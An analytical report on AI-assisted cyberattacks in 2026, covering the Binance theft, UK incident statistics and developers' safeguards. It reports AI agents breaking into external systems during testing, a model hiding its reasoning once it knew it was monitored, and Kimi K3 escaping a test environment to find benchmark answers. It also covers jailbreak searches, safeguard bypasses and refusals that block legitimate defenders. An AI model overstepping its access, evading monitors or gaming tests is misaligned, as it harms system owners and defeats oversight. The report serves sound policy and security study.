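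The attackers used the victim's own AI on 20 October. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers this the only new element of the attack. He argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that none of the other steps required an AI model.

Segal's point is about what the attack needed and doesn't establish what the attackers used. They invented a company, contacted the second engineer through a recruitment site and held several rounds of interviews. A language model could have helped with all of this without leaving a trace on Binance's systems. North Korean hackers could also have done it without a model, so the victim's records can't show whether they used one.

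Even for the one confirmed use, the public accounts don't show how much AI contributed. The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer when they turned to the internal tool. The tool may have saved them some time in reaching the two developers' systems, or it may have made the whole theft possible if they had no other route from that computer.

The theft was an AI-assisted attack under the definition in the opening section, because a model did part of the work. A count limited to attacks in which AI made a decisive difference might leave it out. Any estimate of 2026 losses from AI-assisted attacks could therefore change by $6.3 billion depending on whether it includes this theft.

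The case also shows a limit to vetting customers, because the attackers didn't have to open an account with an AI developer to use Binance's tool. Similarly, several groups in Anthropic's September report got access to AI by stealing legitimate customers' credentials. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access.

### The test incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached external systems during testing. Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers, and planned an independent review with METR. A record of banned accounts would not include such cases, because they involve no attacker whose account could be banned.

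### Biases in the records

Like Google's misuse records, Anthropic's figures cover only the company's own users, and they may miss work those users do with other models. If Claude refuses to help with the later stages of an attack, a user may switch to another model, and Anthropic's records would then show only the preparation. This could explain some of the gap between 67.3% for malware and 6.5% for movement. The activist in the September report did use several models and compared their findings.

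The number of accounts can also differ from the number of attackers, because one person can hold several accounts and a group can share one. Treating 832 accounts as 832 attackers could therefore produce a count that is too high or too low. When an attacker uses stolen credentials, the account's records also mix the attacker's activity with the rightful owner's.

The attackers whom AI developers catch may also be less careful than those they miss. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate exposed an address and several passwords from his own infrastructure. A more careful attacker, whose requests looked like ordinary software work, might never appear in the records. Anthropic has also caught state-linked groups, so it isn't only amateurs who get caught. But nobody knows what fraction of skilled attackers are caught, and those who are better at hacking are probably also better at hiding.

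The record also has a gap for the most capable models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the September cases and points to their stronger safeguards, which may be the reason. But attackers with access to those models would also have had the most to lose by being noticed, and so more reason to hide. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence that the models weren't misused than it first appears.

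Companies have reasons to publicise misuse. A dramatic case can make a model look powerful and a security team look competent, and firms that sell protection benefit from alarm. When Anthropic published its September report, The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that the company makes claims nobody can verify. The complaint is only partly fair, because the report gives technical traces of several attacks that other defenders can look for in their own systems. Those traces can confirm that an attacker was there, but not how much of the work Claude did.

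Developers, victims and employees can also have reasons to play cases down. A developer that describes a serious attack also admits that its safeguards failed for a time, and customers or regulators may hold this against it. Victims may want to hide an intrusion, or to blame it on unusually advanced technology when the cause was an ordinary lapse. Segal pointed out that an employee who ran malicious software during a job interview has to admit to looking for another job in order to report it. He had no evidence that this had happened at Binance, but this motive is a reason to expect late and incomplete reports from any company.

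Investigators could remove some of these doubts by matching developers' records of requests and model actions with victims' records of the damage. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and, where appropriate, with other companies in each of its September cases, so some of this matching may already be happening privately.

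## Attack counts, speed of exploitation and losses

If AI made attacks much more common, national totals should eventually rise, even if nobody could tell which attacks used AI. By December 2026, some totals had reached record highs and others had fallen. Both trends can be accurate because the totals count very different things.

### UK incident counts

The NCSC publishes how many reports it receives, how many incidents it helps to handle, and how many of those incidents it rates as nationally significant. The law firm Slaughter and May says nationally significant incidents cause sustained disruption to essential services or affect national security. The figures for the last four years come from The Record's *Cyber incident reports hit ‘all-time high,’ warns UK NCSC*, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber-Attacks Surge as Threats Hit Harder, Warns NCSC*, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) and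 Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026).

| Year to August | Reports | Incidents handled | Nationally significant | Share of incidents handled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 2,005 | 371 | 62 | 17% |
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 | 21% |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

Nationally significant incidents fell by 61%, to 80, in a year when AI models became far better at hacking. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports a rate that is hard to reconcile with that total. In April 2026, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, put it at four a week, roughly unchanged since the previous October. At that rate, there would have been more than 100 incidents between October and April alone.

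The agency may have narrowed the category or begun to count linked cases as one. The rise in 2025 may also be partly due to how the agency classified incidents, since the number of incidents handled barely changed that year.

The number of cases the agency handles also depends on which ones it takes on. It handled 723 in 2020, according to NCSC (2020), more than twice as many as in 2026, but attacks on the UK have probably not halved since then.

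### Ransomware and data theft

By contrast, cyber incident reports to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, have risen. The ICO recorded 1,371 incidents between July and September 2026, more than in any earlier quarter (Martin, 2026, *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*). Experts told Martin that this count was the best available measure, although it covers only incidents that organisations discover and report.

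Ransomware reports to the ICO fell from 1,253 in 2023 to 752 in 2024 and 620 in 2025, with 321 in the first nine months of 2026. The ICO put most of the new incidents in a catch-all category, so it isn't clear what kind of attack is increasing.

Extortion appears to be rising, judging by the "leak sites" where ransomware gangs name victims to pressure them to pay. The security company Sophos counted more than 1,200 new names worldwide in October 2026, its highest monthly total and nearly two-thirds more than a year earlier. Gangs had named about 350 British organisations by mid-November, up roughly 50% on 2025.

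If gangs increasingly steal data and threaten to publish it without encrypting any files, ransomware reports could fall while leak sites name more victims, because the ICO may not count such cases as ransomware. Leak sites are also a biased sample, because gangs can exaggerate and victims who pay quickly may never be listed. If fewer victims paid, the sites would list more names even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

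Report Fraud, the police reporting service, recorded 323 ransomware victims in a year (Muncaster, 2026, *Over 300 UK Firms Hit by Ransomware in a Year*), about half the ICO's total for 2025. Organisations are legally required to report many personal data breaches to the ICO, but most victims can choose whether to go to the police.

The ICO's count can also overstate the number of separate attacks. Reports involving charities and voluntary organisations rose from 79 to 145 between the second and third quarters of 2026. One break-in at a supplier that serves many charities could produce dozens of reports.

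Companies that help victims recover have also reported a surge, which some in the industry call "Black October". The Israeli firm Sygnia reached full capacity on 29 October, according to The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Employees at several British firms told Martin that they were turning clients away, while others said they were busy but not overwhelmed.

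A small rise in attacks can fill an incident-response firm, so a full firm is weak evidence of how much attacks have increased. If a firm can handle 50 cases a month and usually has 48, a 10% rise would bring it about 53, and it would have to turn away about three victims. Some of the extra work also comes from false alarms, which *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) lists among the burdens on security staff.

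### How attackers get in

If AI has made vulnerabilities easier to exploit, exploitation should account for a growing share of break-ins. The most common way attackers get in differs across three large collections of cases from 2025.

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, which combines cases from many organisations, found that exploiting software vulnerabilities had overtaken stolen credentials as a way into systems for the first time in the report's 19 years (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers only investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, and reports that exploitation had been the most common way in for six years running. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that in its own cases, attackers most often logged in to real accounts that lacked multi-factor authentication.

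| Collection | Period | Most common way in | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verizon | November 2024 to October 2025 | Exploiting a vulnerability | 31% |
| Mandiant | 2025 | Exploiting a vulnerability | 32% |
| Rapid7 | 2025 | Valid accounts without a second login check | 43.9% |

The companies have different clients, so none of these shares describes all break-ins. Mandiant's figures also make Verizon's historic change look less sudden.

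Verizon's researchers think slow patching explains the change better than AI does, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* notes that the median organisation in the Verizon data faced about 50% more critical vulnerabilities than the year before, and that the time to fix them fully rose from 32 days to 43. AI may still have contributed indirectly if it helped researchers find some of the extra vulnerabilities.

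### The time from disclosure to exploitation

Attackers are exploiting flaws sooner, but the two main measures of speed start and stop the clock at different points.

Mandiant measures the time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation of the vulnerability it fixes. The average fell from about five days for 2023 to an estimated minus seven days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began, on average, before the patch was released.

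Rapid7 measures the time between a vulnerability's publication and its addition to a catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Between 2024 and 2025, the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 and the mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5.

Mandiant's average can fall a week before the patch even if attackers exploit most flaws after it. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average is minus seven days. Patching within four days would still protect against nine of the ten. An increase in zero-day attacks can therefore lower the average even if attackers take as long as before to exploit patched flaws.

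Rapid7 measures the time to exploitation up to the date CISA lists a flaw, which may be some time after the first attack. If CISA lists flaws sooner, the measured time falls even if attackers are no faster. Measures of this kind can also make exploitation in recent years look faster than it is, because attackers may not exploit some flaws published in late 2025 until 2027, and those long delays aren't in the data yet. Their absence lowers the mean more than the median.

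The number of exploited flaws has also grown. Rapid7 counted seven newly published, high-severity vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation in 2022, 71 in 2024 and 146 in 2025. The 2025 count was 0.8% of the high-severity vulnerabilities published that year, so defenders who can identify the dangerous ones have far fewer to fix urgently than the total number published.

Faster exploitation matters most to organisations that patch quickly. Suppose attackers start to exploit a flaw after one day instead of five. An organisation that takes 43 days to patch is then exposed for 42 days instead of 38. One that patches in four days used to be safe and is now exposed for three. For the slow organisation, a rise in the number of flaws that attackers exploit is a bigger threat than faster exploitation.

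### Why it is hard to attribute the changes to AI

Attackers don't disclose their tools, and investigators often can't tell what kind of attacker they are dealing with. New Zealand's NCSC (2026) gave specialist support in 77 incidents in the first quarter of 2026 and lacked the evidence to link 31% of them to either states or criminals. It would usually be even harder to find out whether those attackers used a language model.

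Mandiant's investigators found malicious software that queried AI models while it ran. But Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that most intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. This is good evidence that AI wasn't necessary for most of the attacks Mandiant saw, but weaker evidence about how much AI helped attackers, because an attacker who used AI to find an unpatched server more easily would still appear in the records as someone who exploited one.

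The data are also old. Verizon's cases end in October 2025 and Mandiant's in December 2025, so neither can show any effect of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. The NCSC's reporting year includes less than five months after that release. In early November, officials still had not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in patches, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

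Many things besides AI affect attack counts and losses. The pandemic accounted for around 200 of the NCSC's 723 incidents in 2020. States carry out most of the attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure, and their activity changes with wars and diplomacy. A police operation can shut down a gang and reduce ransomware for months. When cryptocurrency prices rise, the same theft produces a larger loss in dollars.

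Criminals can also become much faster without AI, by reorganising their work. Some specialise in breaking into networks and then hand the access over to others, such as ransomware gangs. Mandiant found that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the drop to the first group increasingly installing the second group's tools during the original break-in.

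Even the rise in victims named on leak sites has several possible causes. Rafe Pilling of Sophos attributes it chiefly to three gangs and several smaller, apparently new ones, and says that established groups are also incorporating AI into their work. The new gangs could be a sign that AI has made it easier to start one, but new gangs also form when old ones split up. The worldwide surge was recent, but the number of British victims had climbed steadily all year, so a single new AI model is unlikely to explain both.

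### What size of effect the data could reveal

A change in any of these totals combines AI's effect with everything else:

total this year ÷ total last year = AI's effect × the effect of everything else

AI's net effect on total attacks and losses depends on how much it helps attackers and how much, if at all, it helps defenders. A flat total could mean that AI helps neither side much or helps both a great deal.

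At the current rate, the ICO will record about 428 ransomware incidents in 2026, 31% fewer than in 2025. If AI had increased ransomware incidents by a quarter, they would have fallen by 45% without it. The ICO figures are not enough to tell whether AI had that effect or none, because ransomware reports fell by 40% in 2024 for reasons unrelated to AI.

Small numbers make the problem worse. If the NCSC's count of nationally significant incidents averages 80 a year, chance alone could easily put a single year's count anywhere from about 62 to 98. Chance would move the ICO's quarterly total of 1,371 by only about 5%, but changes in reporting habits could easily move it by more.

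A tenfold rise in successful attacks within a few months would probably be obvious, since none of the yearly changes in these UK counts came close to that. A doubling caused by AI might be visible if several independent series rose together and no other explanation fitted. An increase of 10 or 20% would not be visible in any of them. The data are therefore evidence against a sudden, very large rise in reported attacks before autumn 2026, but they don't rule out that AI caused many thousands of additional ones.

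These measures would also miss an increase in undetected espionage. In Mandiant's espionage cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, so many intrusions from late 2026 won't appear in any statistics until 2027.

Researchers could detect smaller effects by comparing types of attack. If exploitation of newly patched flaws rose soon after a capable model became available, while attacks that gain little from AI stayed flat, AI would be a more likely cause than a general rise in cybercrime. This comparison would require dated records from many victims, sorted by attack method, which the ICO's catch-all category can't provide.

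### Losses

Most incidents are minor. Of the reports that New Zealand's NCSC graded in the first quarter of 2026, 985 were minor and only 13 were significant or highly significant. The table combines the NCSC's counts with invented losses to show how a few incidents can account for most of the total loss.

| Severity | Incidents | Invented loss per incident | Combined loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
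| Minor | 985 | £1,000 | £0.99 million |
| Routine | 31 | £10,000 | £0.31 million |
| Moderate | 15 | £100,000 | £1.5 million |
| Significant | 10 | £1 million | £10 million |
| Highly significant | 3 | £10 million | £30 million |

The three worst incidents account for 70% of the £42.8 million total loss. If AI doubled the number of minor incidents, the count of attacks would almost double but losses would rise by only 2%. One more highly significant incident would raise losses by 23% but hardly change the count.

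Losses are just as uneven. According to government research cited by the NCSC, malicious cyber activity costs UK organisations £14.7 billion a year. In 2025, one attack cost Marks and Spencer an estimated £300 million or more, and Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from another. Direct costs exclude much of the damage to suppliers and the wider economy. The NCSC says the Jaguar Land Rover attack contributed to the UK economy growing by only 0.1% in the third quarter of 2025.

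The $6.3 billion theft from Binance was far larger than either, and nearly a third of that estimate for all UK organisations in a year. A yearly total that includes such a theft could rise sharply even if every other kind of loss fell.

There is no public evidence that the attacks on Marks and Spencer or Jaguar Land Rover depended on AI. The Binance thieves used one of the company's AI tools, but nobody has shown that they needed it. The largest known losses are therefore poor evidence that AI has made attacks more severe. They do show how much damage attackers can cause without AI, and so how much could follow if AI let more people mount such attacks.

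Loss figures also leave out near-disasters. In December 2025 hackers attacked Poland's energy grid, and the UK and EU blamed Russia's security service. The NCSC said 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had worked. Because it failed, it adds little to loss totals, and a near miss made possible by AI would be just as hard to see in them.

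## What is known about the safeguards on hosted models

Attack statistics can't show how many attacks AI caused or how many the developers' safeguards stopped. Most of the evidence on safeguards comes from the developers, who describe what they have built and report how well it withstood testers' attempts to defeat it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is one of the more detailed of these reports, so much of what outsiders know is about OpenAI's models.

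### Capability thresholds

Developers tend to base their thresholds on what a model can do, because they can test that before release but can't measure how much harm the model will cause. Setting the thresholds early helps, since a company with a finished model to sell has an incentive to decide that it isn't very dangerous.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares limits based on a model's capability with limits based on training compute or on risk itself. The computing power used in training is the easiest to measure, but more of it doesn't always mean more risk. A limit on risk itself would be the most direct, but it would depend on estimates as uncertain as those of Murray and colleagues. Most developers have settled on capability as a compromise.

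OpenAI has two such levels for cybersecurity. The table uses a paraphrase of the "High" level from Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models*, and the other companies' wording as of February 2026.

| Developer | Level | What the model can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | High | Enable working zero-day exploits, or assist stealthy intrusions into companies |
| OpenAI | Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
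| Anthropic | Cyber operations | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | Break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, automatically |

The same model could cross one company's risk threshold and not another's. Suppose a model helps thousands of novices break into poorly defended small companies but can't get into hardened systems. It would fall short of OpenAI's Critical level, however much damage the novices did. It might cross Google DeepMind's threshold, which depends on expected harm, but someone would first have to estimate that harm. Whether it crossed Anthropic's would depend on what counts as "significantly", and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have no agreed meaning for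 such words.

The Forum also found that most companies' thresholds focus on help for low-skilled attackers and generally don't address highly skilled, well-funded ones. This is a serious gap because the latter include states, which may be able to do the most damage.

### The first High and Critical ratings

OpenAI's models scored 27% on one set of hacking puzzles in August 2025 and 76% in November. The company then began to plan as though each new model could reach "High", a level of cyber capability it defines, according to its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. OpenAI paired the model with baseline safeguards for all users and a trial of wider access for vetted defenders, according to *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

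It makes sense to err toward a higher rating of a model's ability, because tests can underestimate it and leave a dangerous model with weak protection. The drawback is that a rating that is too high causes needless refusals.

Seven months later, GPT-6 Astra became the first model with a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases the rating on benchmarks and on tests in which experts supervised the model but could not give it ideas. OpenAI reports that in one test, Astra found new flaws in a web browser and exploited them in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It also went from an ordinary user's access to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

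Two successes are weak evidence for "many" hardened systems, and Astra never succeeded against a fully hardened target in Irregular's outside tests. The published evidence was therefore not strong enough to make a Critical rating necessary in September, and OpenAI had to use judgement. AISI's Zero Energy results three months later suggest that OpenAI judged correctly.

A Critical rating affects how OpenAI handles a model internally as well as how it releases it, because someone could steal the model or an agent could do harm without any malicious user. OpenAI encrypted its copies of Astra, monitored all internal work in which the model used tools, and barred staff from using it until it had passed behavioural tests. It also delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened these protections.

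Safeguards change at set capability thresholds, but the underlying risk rises gradually. A model just under OpenAI's Critical threshold can be nearly as useful to an attacker as one just over it. OpenAI rated two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High, the level below Critical, and gave them the safeguards it had designed for the previous generation.

The developer sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. For Astra, OpenAI's leadership made that decision after a recommendation from an internal advisory group. The full report on the safeguards is confidential, partly because publishing it would help attackers, so outsiders can check the reasoning only in outline.

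### Refusals and filters

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. Developers generate both harmful and legitimate requests, including disguised ones, and reward the model for handling each correctly. OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a second, stricter policy, which the company switches on for accounts that look risky. Under that policy, Astra refuses most requests that could be used for either attack or defence.

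Filters are separate programs that check the conversation, so they can stop an answer that the model would otherwise give. OpenAI's filters work in two steps. A fast classifier picks out messages that concern hacking, and a slower AI model compares those messages with the company's rules and blocks the worst. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until a second check clears or blocks it.

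The filters also block some activity that the refusals don't, such as large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities by users outside OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it included safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. An attacker whose request is passed on gets only the weaker model's help, and a defender flagged by mistake still gets an answer. But the defender loses the stronger model on the kind of problem where it would be most useful, and the weaker model may be good enough for some attacks.

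Two layers of safeguards help most when they fail on different requests. If refusals and filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, together they miss 1% when their failures are unrelated, but 10% when they miss the same requests. For this reason, OpenAI trains its refusals and filters for biology separately.

### Account monitoring, bans and identity checks

Requests that look harmless individually may look suspicious together, and attackers can spread a project across conversations, accounts and products. Developers therefore also examine what an account does over time. OpenAI can respond in stages, by monitoring an account more closely, moving it to the stricter policy, withdrawing the most sensitive functions or banning the user. It also invites some flagged users to apply for vetted access, since many flagged users will be security professionals.

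Monitoring is harder when a business builds its own product on a model, because thousands of people may share one account. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier to each user's requests, so it can act against one user without cutting off the rest.

Bans usually come after some damage has been done, since a fast intrusion can be over within hours. A banned user can also try to open a new account or switch to another developer's model.

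Identity checks make new accounts harder to get. For its vetted users, OpenAI combines proof of identity with account monitoring, limits on permitted uses and legal declarations, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Since September 2026 it has required individual members to log in with a physical security key. The key helps protect against account theft, which several groups in Anthropic's misuse records used to get access. It does less against an intruder who already controls the customer's computer, as the Binance thieves did.

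### Tiered access

Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the ordinary models with looser safeguards, for work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research, for people whose job includes developing exploits or simulating attacks.

OpenAI measured how many requests its models completed at each level. "Proof-of-concept exploits" demonstrate that a flaw can be exploited, and "advanced requests" involve some of the techniques most useful to intruders.

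| Access, with GPT-5.6 models | Proof-of-concept exploits | Simulated attacks | Advanced requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 8% | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 66% | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red, GPT-5.6-Cyber | – | – | 95.0% |

Astra shows the same pattern. It completes 2.4% of proof-of-concept exploits for the public and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks, the rate rises from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Blue, it completes only 3.5% of advanced requests. An attacker would therefore gain a lot by stealing a vetted account, so OpenAI needs strict checks at the upper tiers.

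Companies differ in how widely they offer access to models with cyber capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had selected. OpenAI responded a week later with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it presented as a tool for verified defenders in general, not just a few large companies, according to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity*. Limiting access to a few users makes them easier to supervise, but it favours large organisations, which tend to have good security already.

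One way to reach smaller organisations is through their suppliers. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a partner programme that lets vetted security companies use OpenAI's models in the products and services they sell. A small hospital can benefit without applying for access or employing anyone who could use the model. But each such product might also give an intruder another way to access the model.

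OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to Anthropic's approach with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work released on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that only some Daybreak Red customers received the model at first, although OpenAI plans to extend it to all of them. OpenAI rated it Critical, whereas it had rated its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, High. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the launch out of concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

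### Safeguards against the agent itself

Other safeguards are meant to stop an honest user's agent from attacking systems without being asked. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a hacking benchmark. OpenAI later built a test that gave models a similar opportunity. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in more than half the runs, while Astra never did.

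OpenAI now also monitors Astra when it uses tools for outside customers. A separate system reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task that seems to go beyond the user's instructions. It runs alongside the agent without approving each step in advance, so some harm can occur before it reacts. For some software connections, it can raise an alert but can't stop the task.

Astra may also be harder to monitor than earlier models. AISI found that it can do more reasoning without writing it down and has better control over what it writes. Both could help it evade a monitor, but AISI did not test whether it does so in practice. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra revealed less in its written reasoning once it had information that a monitor was reading it, but a monitor that also had access to its actions caught every attack.

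### How well the safeguards hold

OpenAI tests refusals with a fixed set of requests that other AI models wrote to trick its models. GPT-5.5 refused 57% of the hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol 59% and Astra 91.5%. The margin of error is about five percentage points for the older models and three for Astra, so chance can't explain Astra's improvement.

The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because OpenAI chose requests that had been designed to work against earlier models. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise one style of trick, OpenAI took half of the requests from a system it had not used in training. The test leaves out the filters and account monitoring, so real users would find it harder to get harmful help than these rates suggest.

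However, an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt were independent and had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would get past the refusals at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests never work and a trick that works once may work repeatedly. Repeated attempts also make an account easier to notice, so even imperfect refusals make monitoring more effective.

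A greater danger is a single trick that defeats the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI used automated attackers to search for such tricks, and one part of the search used as much computing as one Nvidia A100 chip running for about 23 years. The search found new ways to get help with exploits, which OpenAI then addressed. Four outside companies, which had more information than ordinary users have, found no bypass serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

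Those criteria require a bypass to unlock forbidden help while leaving the model's ability largely intact. They rightly exclude tricks that produce useless answers, but they can also exclude a narrow bypass that would be enough for one attacker with one target. OpenAI found a qualifying bypass in its own search while four outside teams found none, so any one team's failure to find one is only modest reassurance.

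Governments provide a more independent check. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release and passes its findings to developers, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI's experts needed far longer than before to bypass the safeguards of some newer models, but they could still do so for every model they tested. OpenAI also gave AISI and CAISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to examine its abilities and safeguards.

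A safeguard that takes longer to bypass protects against some attackers more than others. A petty criminal may give up after an afternoon, while a state can assign a team to the problem for a month. If one skilled person finds a method and shares it, people without that skill can use it too. How quickly the developer finds and closes such gaps then matters as much as how strong the safeguard was at first.

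### The dual-use trade-off

A request to prove that a flaw is exploitable may come from a company deciding which patch to install first or from someone planning to break into that company. The wording can be identical, and the model can't tell the two requests apart by reading more carefully, because the difference is who is asking and whether they have permission.

Any filter must therefore let some attackers through or block some defenders. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer receives 100,000 such requests, 1,000 of them from attackers. A loose filter blocks 50% of the attackers' requests and 1% of the defenders'. A medium filter blocks 90% of the attackers' requests and 10% of the defenders', and a strict filter blocks 99% and 60%, respectively. In the last row, vetted accounts exempt 80% of the defenders' requests from the strict filter, but attackers get 20 requests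 answered through stolen or fraudulent accounts.

| Setting | Attackers' requests answered | Defenders' requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loose | 500 | 990 |
| Medium | 100 | 9,900 |
| Strict | 10 | 59,400 |
| Strict, with vetted access | 30 | 11,880 |

Vetted access lets through three times as many attackers' requests as the strict filter alone, but it also gives access to four-fifths of the defenders whom that filter would block. The argument for tiers is that vetting gives the developer information that the request doesn't contain.

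Attackers are rare in this example, so even though the medium filter is fairly accurate, only 900 of the 10,800 requests it blocks come from attackers. A developer could truthfully announce that it had blocked 10,800 hacking requests, but readers could infer very little from that about how many attacks it had prevented.

In tests, safeguards substantially hinder legitimate work. In OpenAI's evaluation, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits from testers with ordinary public access. That low rate also indicates protection, because unvetted attackers face the same model. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for approved specialists, completed only 57.3% of advanced requests, and researchers complained of persistent refusals. Refusals also slowed some participants in RAND's trial.

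Safeguards can also disrupt the work of people outside security. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks might slow or stop legitimate tasks that seemed unrelated to hacking, especially long ones. It expected more disruption at first than it ultimately wanted. Nobody has published how many hours defenders lose to safeguards or how many flaws go unfixed as a result.

Supporters of tight limits can argue that blocking a defender does less harm than letting an attacker through. A blocked defender can usually apply for access, use another tool or do the work by hand, while an attacker who gets through may cause irreversible damage. OpenAI's worst cases for Astra include a self-spreading attack on widely used software and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions.

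Supporters of wider access argue that restrictions hinder defenders more than attackers, because defenders obey them. A criminal whom one company refuses may steal an account or switch to an open-weight model, while a hospital's security team goes without. OpenAI makes a version of this argument for Daybreak, saying that defenders have less and less time to prepare before attackers use such tools at scale.

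Limits on hosted models hinder attackers most when they cover abilities that only the strongest hosted models have, such as crossing a hardened network without human help. They do little when free models already provide the same abilities, so blanket restrictions on everything related to hacking are hard to justify. Daybreak Blue removes some of the obstacles that restrictions create for defenders, since both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra completed all the tests of finding, analysing and patching flaws at that access level. But a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software has to know that the programme exists and be willing to go through the checks.

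No public study measures how many attacks safeguards have prevented. A developer can count refusals and bans, but it can't follow refused users to see whether they gave up, succeeded with another model or were never going to attack anyone. A randomised trial would require removing the safeguards for some real attackers, which no responsible developer would do. The closest evidence is OpenAI's claim, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. That claim covers a single incident that involved no malicious user, and it comes from the company responsible for the incident.

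### Legal duties

Laws have begun to require some of these voluntary practices. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers'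 *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither state law sets a capability threshold for hacking or a minimum refusal rate, so developers still choose both.

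## Open-weight models and the time before capabilities spread

Most of the safeguards on hosted models stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). The published model keeps its refusal training, but users can often reverse it easily, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains.

Sometimes an open-weight model has no safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Developers also can't monitor agents that other people run on their own machines. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3, an open-weight model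 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped a test environment in August 2026 to find a benchmark's answers online. OpenAI can pause its own agents when they do such things, but Moonshot can't pause copies of K3 on other people's machines.

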